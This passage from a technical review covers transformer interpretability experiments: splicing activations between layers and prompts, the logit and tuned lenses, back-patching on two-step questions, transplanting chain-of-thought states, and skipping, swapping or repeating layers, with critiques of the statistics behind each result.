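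The splice also leaves the layers below *t* unchanged. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted vectors for names at the placeholder "x" at the end of a prompt and had the model generate a description. With the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom when the vector came from layer 1 or 2, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales at layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. Across many names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then gradually less similar. One possible reason for the decline is that they inserted each vector at the layer it came from. After a splice at layer 9, for example, the lower layers still contain "x", and the model can use it while generating the description.

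### Reading a middle layer at the output

The logit lens is the most extreme forward splice, because it skips every remaining layer. With *W*<sub>U</sub> for the unembedding matrix, it estimates the next-token probabilities from layer ℓ as

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,f(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where *f* leaves the vector unchanged. Linear shortcuts, which Din and others introduced in 2023, use a learned matrix for *f*. The tuned lens, from the same year, also adds a constant vector. (The Jacobian lens calculates its matrix from gradients instead.)

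A learned map can help when a layer stores the answer in a different format from the one the unembedding matrix decodes. Suppose the matrix decodes "Rome" from the first coordinate and "Paris" from the second, but layer 10 stores them the other way round. For the Eiffel Tower, layer 10 produces (2, 0), which the logit lens decodes as "Rome". A learned map that swaps the coordinates gives (0, 2), which the logit lens correctly decodes as "Paris".

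For their version of the tuned lens, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted the matrix *A* and constant *b* by linear regression, choosing the values that best predict the final layer's vector:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \sum\big\lVert A\,h^{(\ell)}+b-h^{(L)}\big\rVert^2$$

Training the map requires no labels, but the map shares part of the problem with probes. If texts about the Eiffel Tower usually lead to "Paris", the map can learn that association and output "Paris" before the network has retrieved the city. The logit lens has no trained parameters of its own, so it can't learn such associations, but it misses content stored in a format different from the final layer's.

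Another method keeps the later layers but changes the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that repeats a series of arbitrary tokens ("cat → cat; hello → hello"), and inserted the vector where the next token to repeat would go. They checked how often the output matched the token the model had originally predicted. From layer 10 upwards, this method beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models they tested, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. So the model's own layers could often decode vectors that the unembedding matrix decoded wrongly. In the first 10 layers every method did badly, probably because the model was still gathering information from the context.

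Splices into prompts like "The capital of X is" can also extract other facts, such as a country's currency. In GPT-J, the splice gave the right currency 51% of the time, compared with 18% for a trained probe, and it did significantly better than the probe on 6 of 12 such tasks. But the comparison favours the splice, because it counted as correct if any target layer produced the answer, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe. The splice worked best with vectors from early layers. When the probe did better, the vectors almost always came from late layers, perhaps because late-layer vectors mainly serve to predict the next token and no longer represent the subject in a form that other layers can use.

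### Changing the distance between layers

In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved one kind of vector to several depths. They gave audio-language models a spoken conversation with a background sound, such as rain, in the first turn only, and at the end asked which of four sounds it was. Qwen2.5-Omni got 70% right when asked immediately and 56% when asked at the sixteenth turn.

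The team took failed 16-turn conversations and overwrote the vector at the last token in layer 25. Accuracy rose from 13% to 75% when the replacement came from a correctly answered conversation with the same sound. A donor with a different sound gave 17%, and a donor with the same sound from another failed conversation gave 22%. The last control shows that matching the sound's dataset label isn't enough; the donor run must also have processed the sound successfully. But a vector this close to the output may already hold the answer to the question. A donor with a different sound would then supply a wrong answer, so the low accuracy in that control doesn't rule this out.

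Xiao and colleagues also kept the donor layer fixed and changed the target layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, the splice worked well at the original layer and up to four layers above it. Eight layers below, it added at most 7 percentage points. They conclude that the recoverable sound information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. However, the donor vector was the same at each depth, so it carried the same information wherever it was inserted. A better explanation is that the layers between the lower target and the original layer either couldn't use the vector or overwrote it when they ran again. With only three distances tested, the results don't show how quickly the effect fades.

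### Sending a late activation back to an early layer

Backward splices have sometimes corrected a language model's wrong answer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon (the "bridge entity"), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the wording was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then collected cases where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong.

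"Hopping Too Late" introduces back-patching, which runs a prompt once and saves a vector from a later layer, then runs the same prompt again and inserts the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. For a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the paper tries this at the last token of "Imagine" and at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Failed questions | Recovered at "Imagine" | Recovered at the last token |
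|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These figures are much less impressive than they look, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of giving the right answer by accident, 39% of the questions would count as recovered. This shows how much a large search can inflate a small effect. It isn't an estimate of the error, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so real attempts aren't independent. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and 3,160 pairs, so the search makes far more attempts on it than on the smaller models. A fairer baseline would be the same search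 with random or unrelated vectors.

The same rule applies to questions the model had already answered correctly. All of them counted as still correct because at least one pair of layers preserved each answer. Using one pair for every question could still make many of the answers wrong. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance.

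In LLaMA 2 13B, most of the successful splices at the last token moved an activation from an upper layer to a lower one. Accidental successes would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

### Was the second fact looked up too late?

Biran and colleagues think the model identifies John Lennon in its early layers and looks up his spouse only in the later ones. If the later layers don't store that fact, the lookup fails. Back-patching moves a later activation back to the early layers, which do store many facts, so that the lookup can happen there.

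To check whether the bridge entity appears before the final answer, they inserted vectors from each layer into a prompt designed to elicit a description, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues had done. In LLaMA 2 13B, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear later when the model answers incorrectly. It appeared later in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9, compared with 8.9 for correct answers), but slightly earlier in the other two. This is fairly weak evidence that a late first step causes the failures.

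Liu and colleagues challenge the idea that models resolve the steps of a question in order. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three or four steps. On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This pattern, which they call layer-order inversion, occurred in 37% of the two-step questions, 46% of the three-step questions and 70% of the four-step questions for which they could read both entities.

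In their account, early layers recall many facts that fit the wording of the question, sometimes including the final answer, and attention in deeper layers then selects among them. Back-patching works because it strengthens an answer that the early layers recalled too weakly.

There are two problems with using this result against Biran and colleagues. First, on two-step questions, the kind they studied, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in Llama, as expected (at layer 4.6 on average, versus 10.1 for the answer). Second, reading vectors from shallow layers is noisy, because the model may name a common country or city that is sometimes the answer. However, the four-step inversion in Llama survived filters that removed the outputs least related to the question, so noise may not explain all of it.

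Being able to read an answer early doesn't show that the model uses it, either. Liu and colleagues tested this by inserting activations from a noised run into a normal one. In GPT-J, damaging the shallow layers near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging them at the subject. In Llama, damage near the end had a much smaller effect than damage at the subject. But the average inversion on four-step questions appeared in Llama, not GPT-J, so the model with the clearer inversion relied less on the early signal.

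Small models trained for the task provide better evidence of step-by-step lookup. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on invented facts about people. The networks that learned to answer found each intermediate person in a deeper layer than the one before. Longer chains required far more data, up to 100 times as many questions for four steps as for two. Transformers can therefore learn step-by-step lookup, but models trained on ordinary text may use a mixture of methods.

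Back-patching alone can't show which account is right, since it would sometimes work under either one. Knowing what the successful vectors contain would help. If back-patching works with a vector that identifies Lennon but not Ono, the early layers must have looked up the spouse. If it works only with vectors that already contain Ono, the early layers may just be amplifying the answer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues split "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic" into two parts and blocked attention between them. They then inserted the vector from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic" at the end of "The current CEO of". The inserted vector was computed without access to the word "CEO", so nothing prompted the model to work out the CEO's name in advance. Vicuna 13B got 50% of such questions right after the splice, compared with 20% when it answered normally.

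The result is promising, but the sample is small. Of 1,104 two-step questions, only 46 had steps that the model could do separately, so 50% means 23 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%. A splice again counted as successful if any combination of layers worked, which allows up to 1,600 attempts in a 40-layer model, while the normal run had one. Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.71%, but this baseline allowed only 20 tokens of output, too few for much reasoning. That figure also doesn't match a whole number of questions out of 46, so it may come from a slightly different set.

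### Training the model to make its own backward splice

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a failure that only partly fits the "too late" explanation. They gave Llama-2-7B questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. On 568 questions about people, the model ranked the right answer above the two obvious wrong ones 52% of the time. It ranked the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, Maria, highest of the three 42% of the time.

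Their analysis suggests that the upper layers at "mother" already favour "Maria". Attention copies this to the end of the prompt at around layer 28, leaving only a few layers to find her spouse. On this account, those layers do perform the second lookup, which raises the score for "Leopold", but the copied information raises the score for the intermediate answer, "Maria", by more.

Back attention gives the lower layers access to what the upper layers have computed. The model runs once as usual. A new attention block then forms its queries from a low layer and its keys and values from higher ones:

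$$B=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W_Q)(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)h_{\text{high}}W_V W_O$$

The *W* matrices are learned and *d′* is the size of the queries and keys. The model adds *B* to the low layer's input, rather than overwriting one vector, and runs again from there. *B* is a weighted mixture from many layers and positions, with weights that depend on the question. On the Mozart question, the block mainly moved information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, which is the splice needed according to the analysis.

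With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on the two-step questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Some of the gain may have come from training, since only the models with back attention had trained on the task. In another experiment, the team trained back attention blocks at different layers of Llama-7B on sums of three numbers. Accuracy was 67.1% without a block, peaked at 93.2% with one at layer 6, and declined steadily at higher layers. All these versions had the same training, so the decline suggests that reaching a low layer matters, although a higher block also has fewer layers to read from.

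Among small networks trained from scratch on sums, a one-layer network reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer network 92.5%, and a one-layer network with back attention 93.8%. All three had the same training data, but the network with back attention also runs its layer twice.

### Moving a state from written reasoning into a direct answer

Language models usually do better on multi-step problems if they write out their reasoning, known as chain of thought. Splicing can test whether a single state from that reasoning contains information the model lacks when it answers directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried this on 1,319 school maths problems. They ran the model on each problem twice, once letting it write out its reasoning and once telling it to give only the final number. They copied the residual stream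 at one token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer, then let the model continue.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one splice produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These are again results for the best of many attempts, since a reasoning text of 180 tokens, with 16 layers to choose from, allows 2,880 splices per problem. Individual splices succeeded 18% to 33% of the time in Llama, depending on the layer, and 24% to 35% in Qwen. Qwen already solved 19.8% of the problems directly, so a typical splice helped it only modestly.

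As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful splices in Llama and replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. The model still got 20.7% of those cases right. Most of the successes therefore depended on the vector's direction, but about a fifth didn't require any information from the reasoning. In those cases, the random vector may have worked by disrupting the instruction not to show any steps.

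What the model wrote afterwards points the same way:

| Llama's output after the splice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When the model gave only a number, splicing barely improved its accuracy. The successful splices mostly worked by getting it to write out steps. The base prompt contains the same problem, so a vector that only meant "start reasoning" could raise accuracy a great deal without carrying any part of the solution. Vectors from early in the reasoning also worked best. With enough room to write, one fixed token position and layer in the first quarter recovered up to 80% of the problems, close to the model's usual accuracy with written reasoning.

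A donor from a different problem can separate a general signal to reason from information about the solution. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used this control on 32 word problems with a model of half a billion parameters. They copied attention-head outputs from the reasoning to the position right after "The answer is" in a run without reasoning, and measured the next-token probabilities there, before the model could write any steps. Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but copying a set of heads together moved the output towards what the model produces after reasoning. Donors from other problems had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random activations did not reproduce it. In this very small test, the heads therefore seem to carry both a general signal and information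 specific to the problem.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the splices to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about dates. In the late layers they used, 17% of the reasoning states in Llama and 28% in Qwen produced the right answer. For each question they averaged the states that worked (*c*<sup>+</sup>) and those that didn't (*c*<sup>−</sup>). They then turned the vector *z* at the end of the direct prompt to point in a direction built from both, while keeping its length:

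$$z_{\text{new}}=\lVert z\rVert\,\frac{c^{+}-0.5\,c^{-}}{\lVert c^{+}-0.5\,c^{-}\rVert}$$

| Direction of the vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Average of the states that worked | 80% | 82% |
| Direction from the formula | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the states that failed | 9% | 16% |
| Formula direction, averaged over all questions in a task | 46% | 50% |

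With written reasoning, the models scored 69% and 77%, using roughly 200 tokens of output per question. With the new direction, they scored higher using about 19. The last row is evidence against the idea that the vector only makes the model start reasoning, because in that case one direction per task should have worked. The shared direction led the models to write more than in a normal direct answer, but it didn't make them more accurate.

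However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which states had worked. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", every state that makes the model output "true" counts as a success, so the average may encode little more than "output true". Llama's outputs on such logic questions averaged 3 tokens. The arithmetic tasks are more informative because the model wrote out a short calculation, averaging 39 tokens on the school maths problems, and about matched its accuracy with full reasoning. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, without the reasoning or the correct answer, accuracy was the same as when the activations were left unchanged.

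## Exchanging, skipping and repeating whole layers

A forward splice skips some layers at one token position, and a backward splice runs some layers twice at that position. An experimenter can do the same for every token by changing the sequence of layers the network runs.

Normally the residual stream passes through layers 4, 5, 6 and 7 in that order. If layers 5 and 6 are swapped, the order becomes 4, 6, 5, 7, and layer 6 receives a vector that layer 5 hasn't yet changed. The table applies this and four other common operations to an invented network in which layer 4 outputs (1, 1), layer 5 always adds 2 to the first coordinate, and layer 6 always adds 3 to the second.

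| Operation | Route | Vector reaching layer 7 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6, 7 | (3, 4) | |
| Skip layer 5 | 4, 6, 7 | (1, 4) | Whether the network can do without layer 5 |
| Replace layer 5 with a copy of layer 6 | 4, 6, 6, 7 | (1, 7) | Whether layer 6 can do layer 5's job |
| Exchange layers 5 and 6 | 4, 6, 5, 7 | (3, 4) | Whether their order matters |
| Repeat layer 5 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | (5, 4) | Whether a second pass helps or harms |
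| Average both layers' weights into one layer | 4, average, 7 | (2, 2.5) | Whether their weights are compatible |

The exchange changes nothing here, even though the two layers do completely different things. Real layers respond to their input, so the general case needs a formula. Write *g*₅(*x*) for what layer 5 adds to a vector *x*, and *g*₆(*x*) for what layer 6 adds. The normal output minus the exchanged output is

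$$\big[g_6(x+g_5(x))-g_6(x)\big]-\big[g_5(x+g_6(x))-g_5(x)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much layer 6's contribution changes if layer 5 has already run, and the second measures the reverse. If both are small, the order hardly matters. Neither bracket compares *g*₅ with *g*₆, so a network that tolerates reordering can show that two layers work independently, but not that they do the same thing.

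### A tolerant middle and fragile ends

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried most of these operations on Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They tested Llama on science questions, common sense, word prediction and school maths, and rescaled the scores so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the intact model. Skipping one layer or exchanging two neighbours did little damage, except among the first and last few layers.

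They then altered a block around the centre of the network and made it steadily larger. These were the results, from most to least harmful:

1. Running the centre layer repeatedly in place of the whole block soon reduced the model to guessing.
2. Skipping the block caused a gradual decline.
3. Running the block's layers in parallel on the same input and averaging their outputs did somewhat better.
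4. Running the layers in reverse order did better still.
5. Running them in random order, or looping the parallel version three times, did the least harm.

Running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them. If a middle layer couldn't use vectors from an unfamiliar depth, it would mostly add noise, so skipping it would work better. This is good evidence that the middle layers share a format. The centre layer couldn't replace the others, which suggests that they perform different computations on vectors in that format.

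The improvement from looping the parallel layers is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have contributed. They found that the best number of loops rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. But averaging the outputs of *M* layers divides each layer's contribution by *M*, and extra loops make up for that, so some of the improvement could come from restoring the updates to their normal size.

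Layer order mattered most for maths problems and science questions, where scores fell fastest under most of the changes. Those tasks probably need one layer to build on another's result. The Llama results are cleaner than BERT's because the standard procedure for testing BERT includes fine-tuning, which let the model adapt to its new layout.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made smaller changes to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, either deleting one layer or swapping two adjacent layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of the original models' accuracy at predicting the next token. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

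Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged the models' predictions, spreading their probability over many tokens. Exchanging the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

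### Replaceable and reorderable layers

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured replacement and exchange separately and found that they can give very different results. Let *p* be the intact model's next-token probabilities. With layer *i* overwritten by a copy of layer *j*, they become *p*<sub>i←j</sub>, and with the two layers exchanged, *p*<sub>i↔j</sub>. Averaging over prompts *x*, the two distances are

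$$d_{\text{replace}}(i,j)=\max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\Big)$$

$$d_{\text{exchange}}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j})$$

Either layer can replace the other, and the formula uses the worse of the two results. Garcia treats a replacement distance below 0.05 as strong similarity and one between 0.05 and 0.10 as conditional similarity.

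Garcia tested replacement on all 276 pairs of GPT-2-Medium's 24 layers, using 100 prompts. The distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs and below 0.05 for 18 of those. Nine of the ten closest pairs were within layers 4 to 8, counting from 0, and layers 3 to 12 formed a looser cluster. The first layer couldn't replace any other. The results for the last layer are unclear, because the paper reports distances above 2.0 for every pair involving it, but also reports distances below 0.10 for every neighbouring pair except the first two layers, which would include the last two.

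Replacement and exchange gave about the same distances in GPT-2-Medium, but not in two newer models. The table also shows how much perplexity increased when Garcia used each distance to choose layers to delete. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a smaller increase is better.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 102, up to three layers apart | 31, all neighbours |
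| Smallest replacement distance | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Smallest exchange distance | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity, three layers deleted by replacement distance | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| Perplexity, three layers deleted by exchange distance | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| Perplexity, five layers deleted by replacement distance | +116.5% | +84.7% |
| Perplexity, five layers deleted by exchange distance | +45.4% | +85.0% |

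Layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, like layers 5 and 6 of the invented network, can be exchanged but can't replace each other. Exchanging them gave a distance of 0.056, while replacing one with the other gave 0.334. In Qwen, 18 pairs had an exchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. In Llama, most pairs of neighbouring layers passed both tests.

The advantage in choosing which layers to delete is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Garcia got the 10.2% figure by restricting deletions to a cluster of similar layers. Without that restriction, choosing layers by exchange distance raised perplexity by 15.3%, still less than a third of the increase with replacement distance. In Llama, deleting three layers at random raised perplexity by 40.4%, so neither distance helped with three deletions. Both helped with five, where deleting at random raised perplexity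 by 142.1%.

Across pairs in Qwen, replacement distance correlated more strongly than exchange distance with the harm from deleting a layer (0.78, compared with 0.62). But the harm from deleting the first layer it selected was 11.2%, compared with 2.5% for the first layer selected by exchange distance.

Averaging two layers' weights gave the most extreme result. Deleting layer 5 from GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, but averaging layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, into one layer raised it by 677%. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with their neurons in a different order, and in that case averaging blends unrelated neurons.

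Tolerance of reordering also appears to be local. In Qwen, the exchange distance averaged about half the replacement distance for neighbouring layers, but the two were almost equal for layers three apart. The difference between the distances grows during training, rising in Pythia-1.4B from an average of 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. Garcia attributes this rise to layers becoming specialised, but part of it may occur because changing the layers of an untrained network has little effect on its output.

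Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks and then repaired the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning. According to Garcia, some models could lose up to half their layers this way with minimal degradation. Because the models were fine-tuned after the deletion, this shows that the remaining layers can learn to manage without the missing ones, but not that the missing layers did nothing in the original network.

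### Why repeating one layer fails and repeating a block can work

Repeating the centre layer was the most damaging change to Llama2-7B. Yet Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes reaching first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard with a version of Qwen2-72B that ran a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights. The leaderboard ranked open models on six benchmarks.

The two experiments are less alike than they sound. On a short stretch of network, they would change the route like this:

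| Experiment | Original route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 6, 6, 6, 8 |
| Ng | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The first loses everything that layers 5 and 7 would have added. The second keeps every layer and runs each only one extra time. Sun and colleagues also went much further than the table shows, altering 17 layers of Llama2-7B so that the centre layer ran 17 times in a row.

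Whether a repeat helps also depends on how the layers respond to their own output. Suppose one layer adds 2 to a number and another moves it halfway to 10. Starting from 0, the first layer reaches 34 after 17 passes, while the second gives 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and settles near 10. Repeating a layer helps if it moves the state closer to a good value, and does harm if it keeps pushing the state in the same direction.

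*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) explains repetition in roughly these terms. It treats each layer as one step in approximating a continuous process, and repetition as a way to take finer steps. Strictly, a finer approximation needs smaller steps as well as more of them. An experimenter can shrink a step by mixing the block's output with its input:

$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\big(x+g(x)\big)=x+\alpha\,g(x)$$

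With α = ½, two passes through the halving layer take the number from 0 to 2.5 and then to 4.375. This is almost as far as one full pass would take it, but the second half-step is computed from the result of the first. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also uses interpolation to keep repeated blocks stable, and reports modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks. Both works leave the weights unchanged, so they support Ng's basic finding.

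Ng's explanation for the finding has less support. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, posted as dnhkng, Ng argues that training creates circuits about seven layers long that work only as a whole. Ng's evidence is that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng also says that all the benchmark scores rose, but the post's results table contradicts this.

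Other hobbyists have found gains from repeating shorter blocks. In *LLM Circuit Finder*, xlayn repeated three layers of Devstral-24B and raised its score on a logical deduction test from 0.22 to 0.76. *One Layer, +12%* reports a gain in a small model from repeating one layer. Such circuits, if they exist, are therefore not always seven layers long.

These results come from searches over many possible blocks (667 configurations in *One Layer, +12%*), so the best scores probably overstate the benefit. Selecting the best score cannot fully explain a jump from 0.22 to 0.76, but the original model may have been failing partly because of how it formatted its answers.

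*From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared blocks more systematically. It divided a network into six blocks of four layers and, in the final phase of training, adapted one block at a time to loop. The third and fourth blocks were usually the best to loop. This supports looping the middle layers, although here the model could adapt to the repetition during training.

Adding layers can also leave a model's scores almost unchanged. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes copying some of the layers in a Korean-English model. Before any further training, the deeper model did about as well as the original. But the developers had picked the layers whose outputs most resembled their inputs, so a second pass through them would be expected to change little.

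### Duplicating attention alone

*Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) found that duplicating self-attention layers helped most at the beginning of the network. The experiments used four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and ten reasoning and language tasks. One extra copy of a layer in the first 10% of the network raised scores by an average of 8.8%. The effects were mixed in the middle layers and mostly negative in later ones.

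Further copies brought diminishing returns. On an odd-word-out task, Pythia-160M improved by 7% with one extra copy of the first layer, 18% with two and 22% with four. Duplicating the first layer in two larger models raised scores by 8.4% in Pythia-6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

These percentages are relative to the original score. If a model gets 25% of questions right, an 8.8% improvement raises its score only to 27.2%. Some tasks were also tiny. One had 39 questions, so one more correct answer would add 2.6 percentage points.

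A separate experiment better supports the pattern. The team trained a small module to set how much of the duplicated layer's output to use, along with a new output layer for answering questions about a text. The module learned to use the duplicate's output almost entirely for early layers and much less for deeper ones.

The first layer is the most harmful to remove because every later layer needs its encoding. It is also the best to duplicate, because duplication keeps that encoding and lets each token gather information from its neighbours again. These results are consistent with the gains from repeating middle blocks, since those blocks included the MLPs and contained several layers in sequence.

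### Three regions of depth

These experiments suggest that the layers fall roughly into three groups. The first few turn tokens into a usable encoding, the many middle layers process it in a shared format, and the last few convert the result into a prediction.

Lad and colleagues examined what each region of the network does. Attention in the early layers concentrates on the previous few tokens. For example, one head in the third layer of Pythia-2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. A network has to do something like this before it can represent the four tokens of "Colosseum" as one landmark. Later layers couldn't easily do this instead, which would explain why the beginning of the network is so fragile.

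In the next layers, probes become much better at recovering facts about the text, but the next-token predictions read out with the logit lens improve little. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common about halfway through the network and peak at about 85% of its depth. In the last layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that lower token scores. Lad and colleagues therefore divide the network into four stages, with the middle band split in two at the point where the model starts turning concepts into predictions. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy.

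The Jacobian lens is another way to locate the middle. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space band between about 38% and 92% of the depth. In Qwen3.6-27B, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* places the start of the band at layer 24 of 64, also about 38%. The table compares these boundaries with those from other tests.

| Evidence for a middle region | Model | Approximate share of depth |
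|---|---|---|
| Activations resemble one another | Llama2-13B | 10% to 95% |
| Layers can replace one another | GPT-2-Medium | 13% to 54% |
| Blocks work best when looped | A model with six four-layer blocks | 33% to 67% |
| The lens shows unspoken concepts | Claude | 38% to 92% |
| The lens shows unspoken concepts | Qwen3.6-27B | From 38%, with no sharp end |

In all the tests, the first and last layers differ from the middle ones, but the depth at which the middle begins varies from test to test. Layers between about 10% and 38% of the network's depth may share a format while still building concepts that the network can't yet express in words.

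The lens could also explain some of the difference. It relies on average effects on the final layer, which become weaker and less consistent for layers further from it. An early layer might therefore contain a concept that the lens doesn't show.

The upper boundary also varies. When Qwen3.6-27B answered a question about sport, unspoken words related to the topic filled the middle band but disappeared from the last eight layers, while the words of the answer remained. When it answered a question about the largest land animal, some unspoken words remained near the top. The change from concepts to output words is gradual and depends on the prompt.

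Some training methods already use this division. *UpLoop* (2026) turns a 16-layer network into a 32-layer one by keeping the first four and last four layers and using three copies of the eight in between. The copies can then change separately during further training, so the method treats the repeated layers as a starting point and doesn't assume that one set of eight is enough for all three positions.

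### Models trained to repeat their layers

Looped transformers use the same layers several times by design, so their training can make repetition useful. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares two of these models. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two initial layers, four core layers that ran 16 times in these experiments, and two final layers.

In Ouro, each loop has its own middle band, roughly from layer 24 to layer 40. On a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, the lens showed only words such as "footwear" and "shoe" in the first loop, and "Italy" appeared in the second. By the end of the third loop, the model's top prediction matched its final one for 92% of tokens in ordinary text.

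Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token directly. The lens could follow "Italy" from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from one loop's middle band to the next loop's, even though the concept was present in both. The study concludes that each loop converts its result into an output format, from which the next loop rebuilds the concept. A late output region can therefore appear four times in one run, with new rounds of encoding in between.

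Changing a concept in one loop may fail because the next loop restores the original, so the experimenter has to keep making the change in every remaining loop. A failed swap in a single loop would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

In Huginn, by contrast, when the question was about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable on the second or third pass through the core and stayed readable until the last. This looks as if the core's state stores the answer, but Huginn also feeds the encoded input back into the core on every pass. To find out whether the state or the input mattered, the researchers left the core's state alone and replaced the encoded input with one from a prompt that differed by a single word.

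The answer changed to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at the 12th pass. The old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn evidently keeps recomputing the concept from the input instead of storing it. The same layers therefore do the same work on every pass, but their output depends on continued access to the first layers' encoding.

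## Joining two networks to test whether they share a representation

Huginn's core could use the swapped input because the same two initial layers had encoded both prompts. Two separately trained networks don't share an encoding in this way, even if they do the same task equally well. Model stitching tests whether their encodings differ only superficially. An experimenter takes the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains a small adapter between them. If the joined network does the task almost as well as the receiver did alone, the two networks supposedly represent the input in compatible ways.

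Write *A* for the sender, *B* for the receiver and *s* for the adapter. If the experimenter keeps the first ℓ layers of *A* and the layers after *m* in *B*, the joined network computes

$$B_{>m}\big(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure the result by the stitching penalty. With *L* for the error on the task and *S* for the permitted adapters, it is

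$$\min_{s\in S} L\big(B_{>m}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big)-L(B)$$

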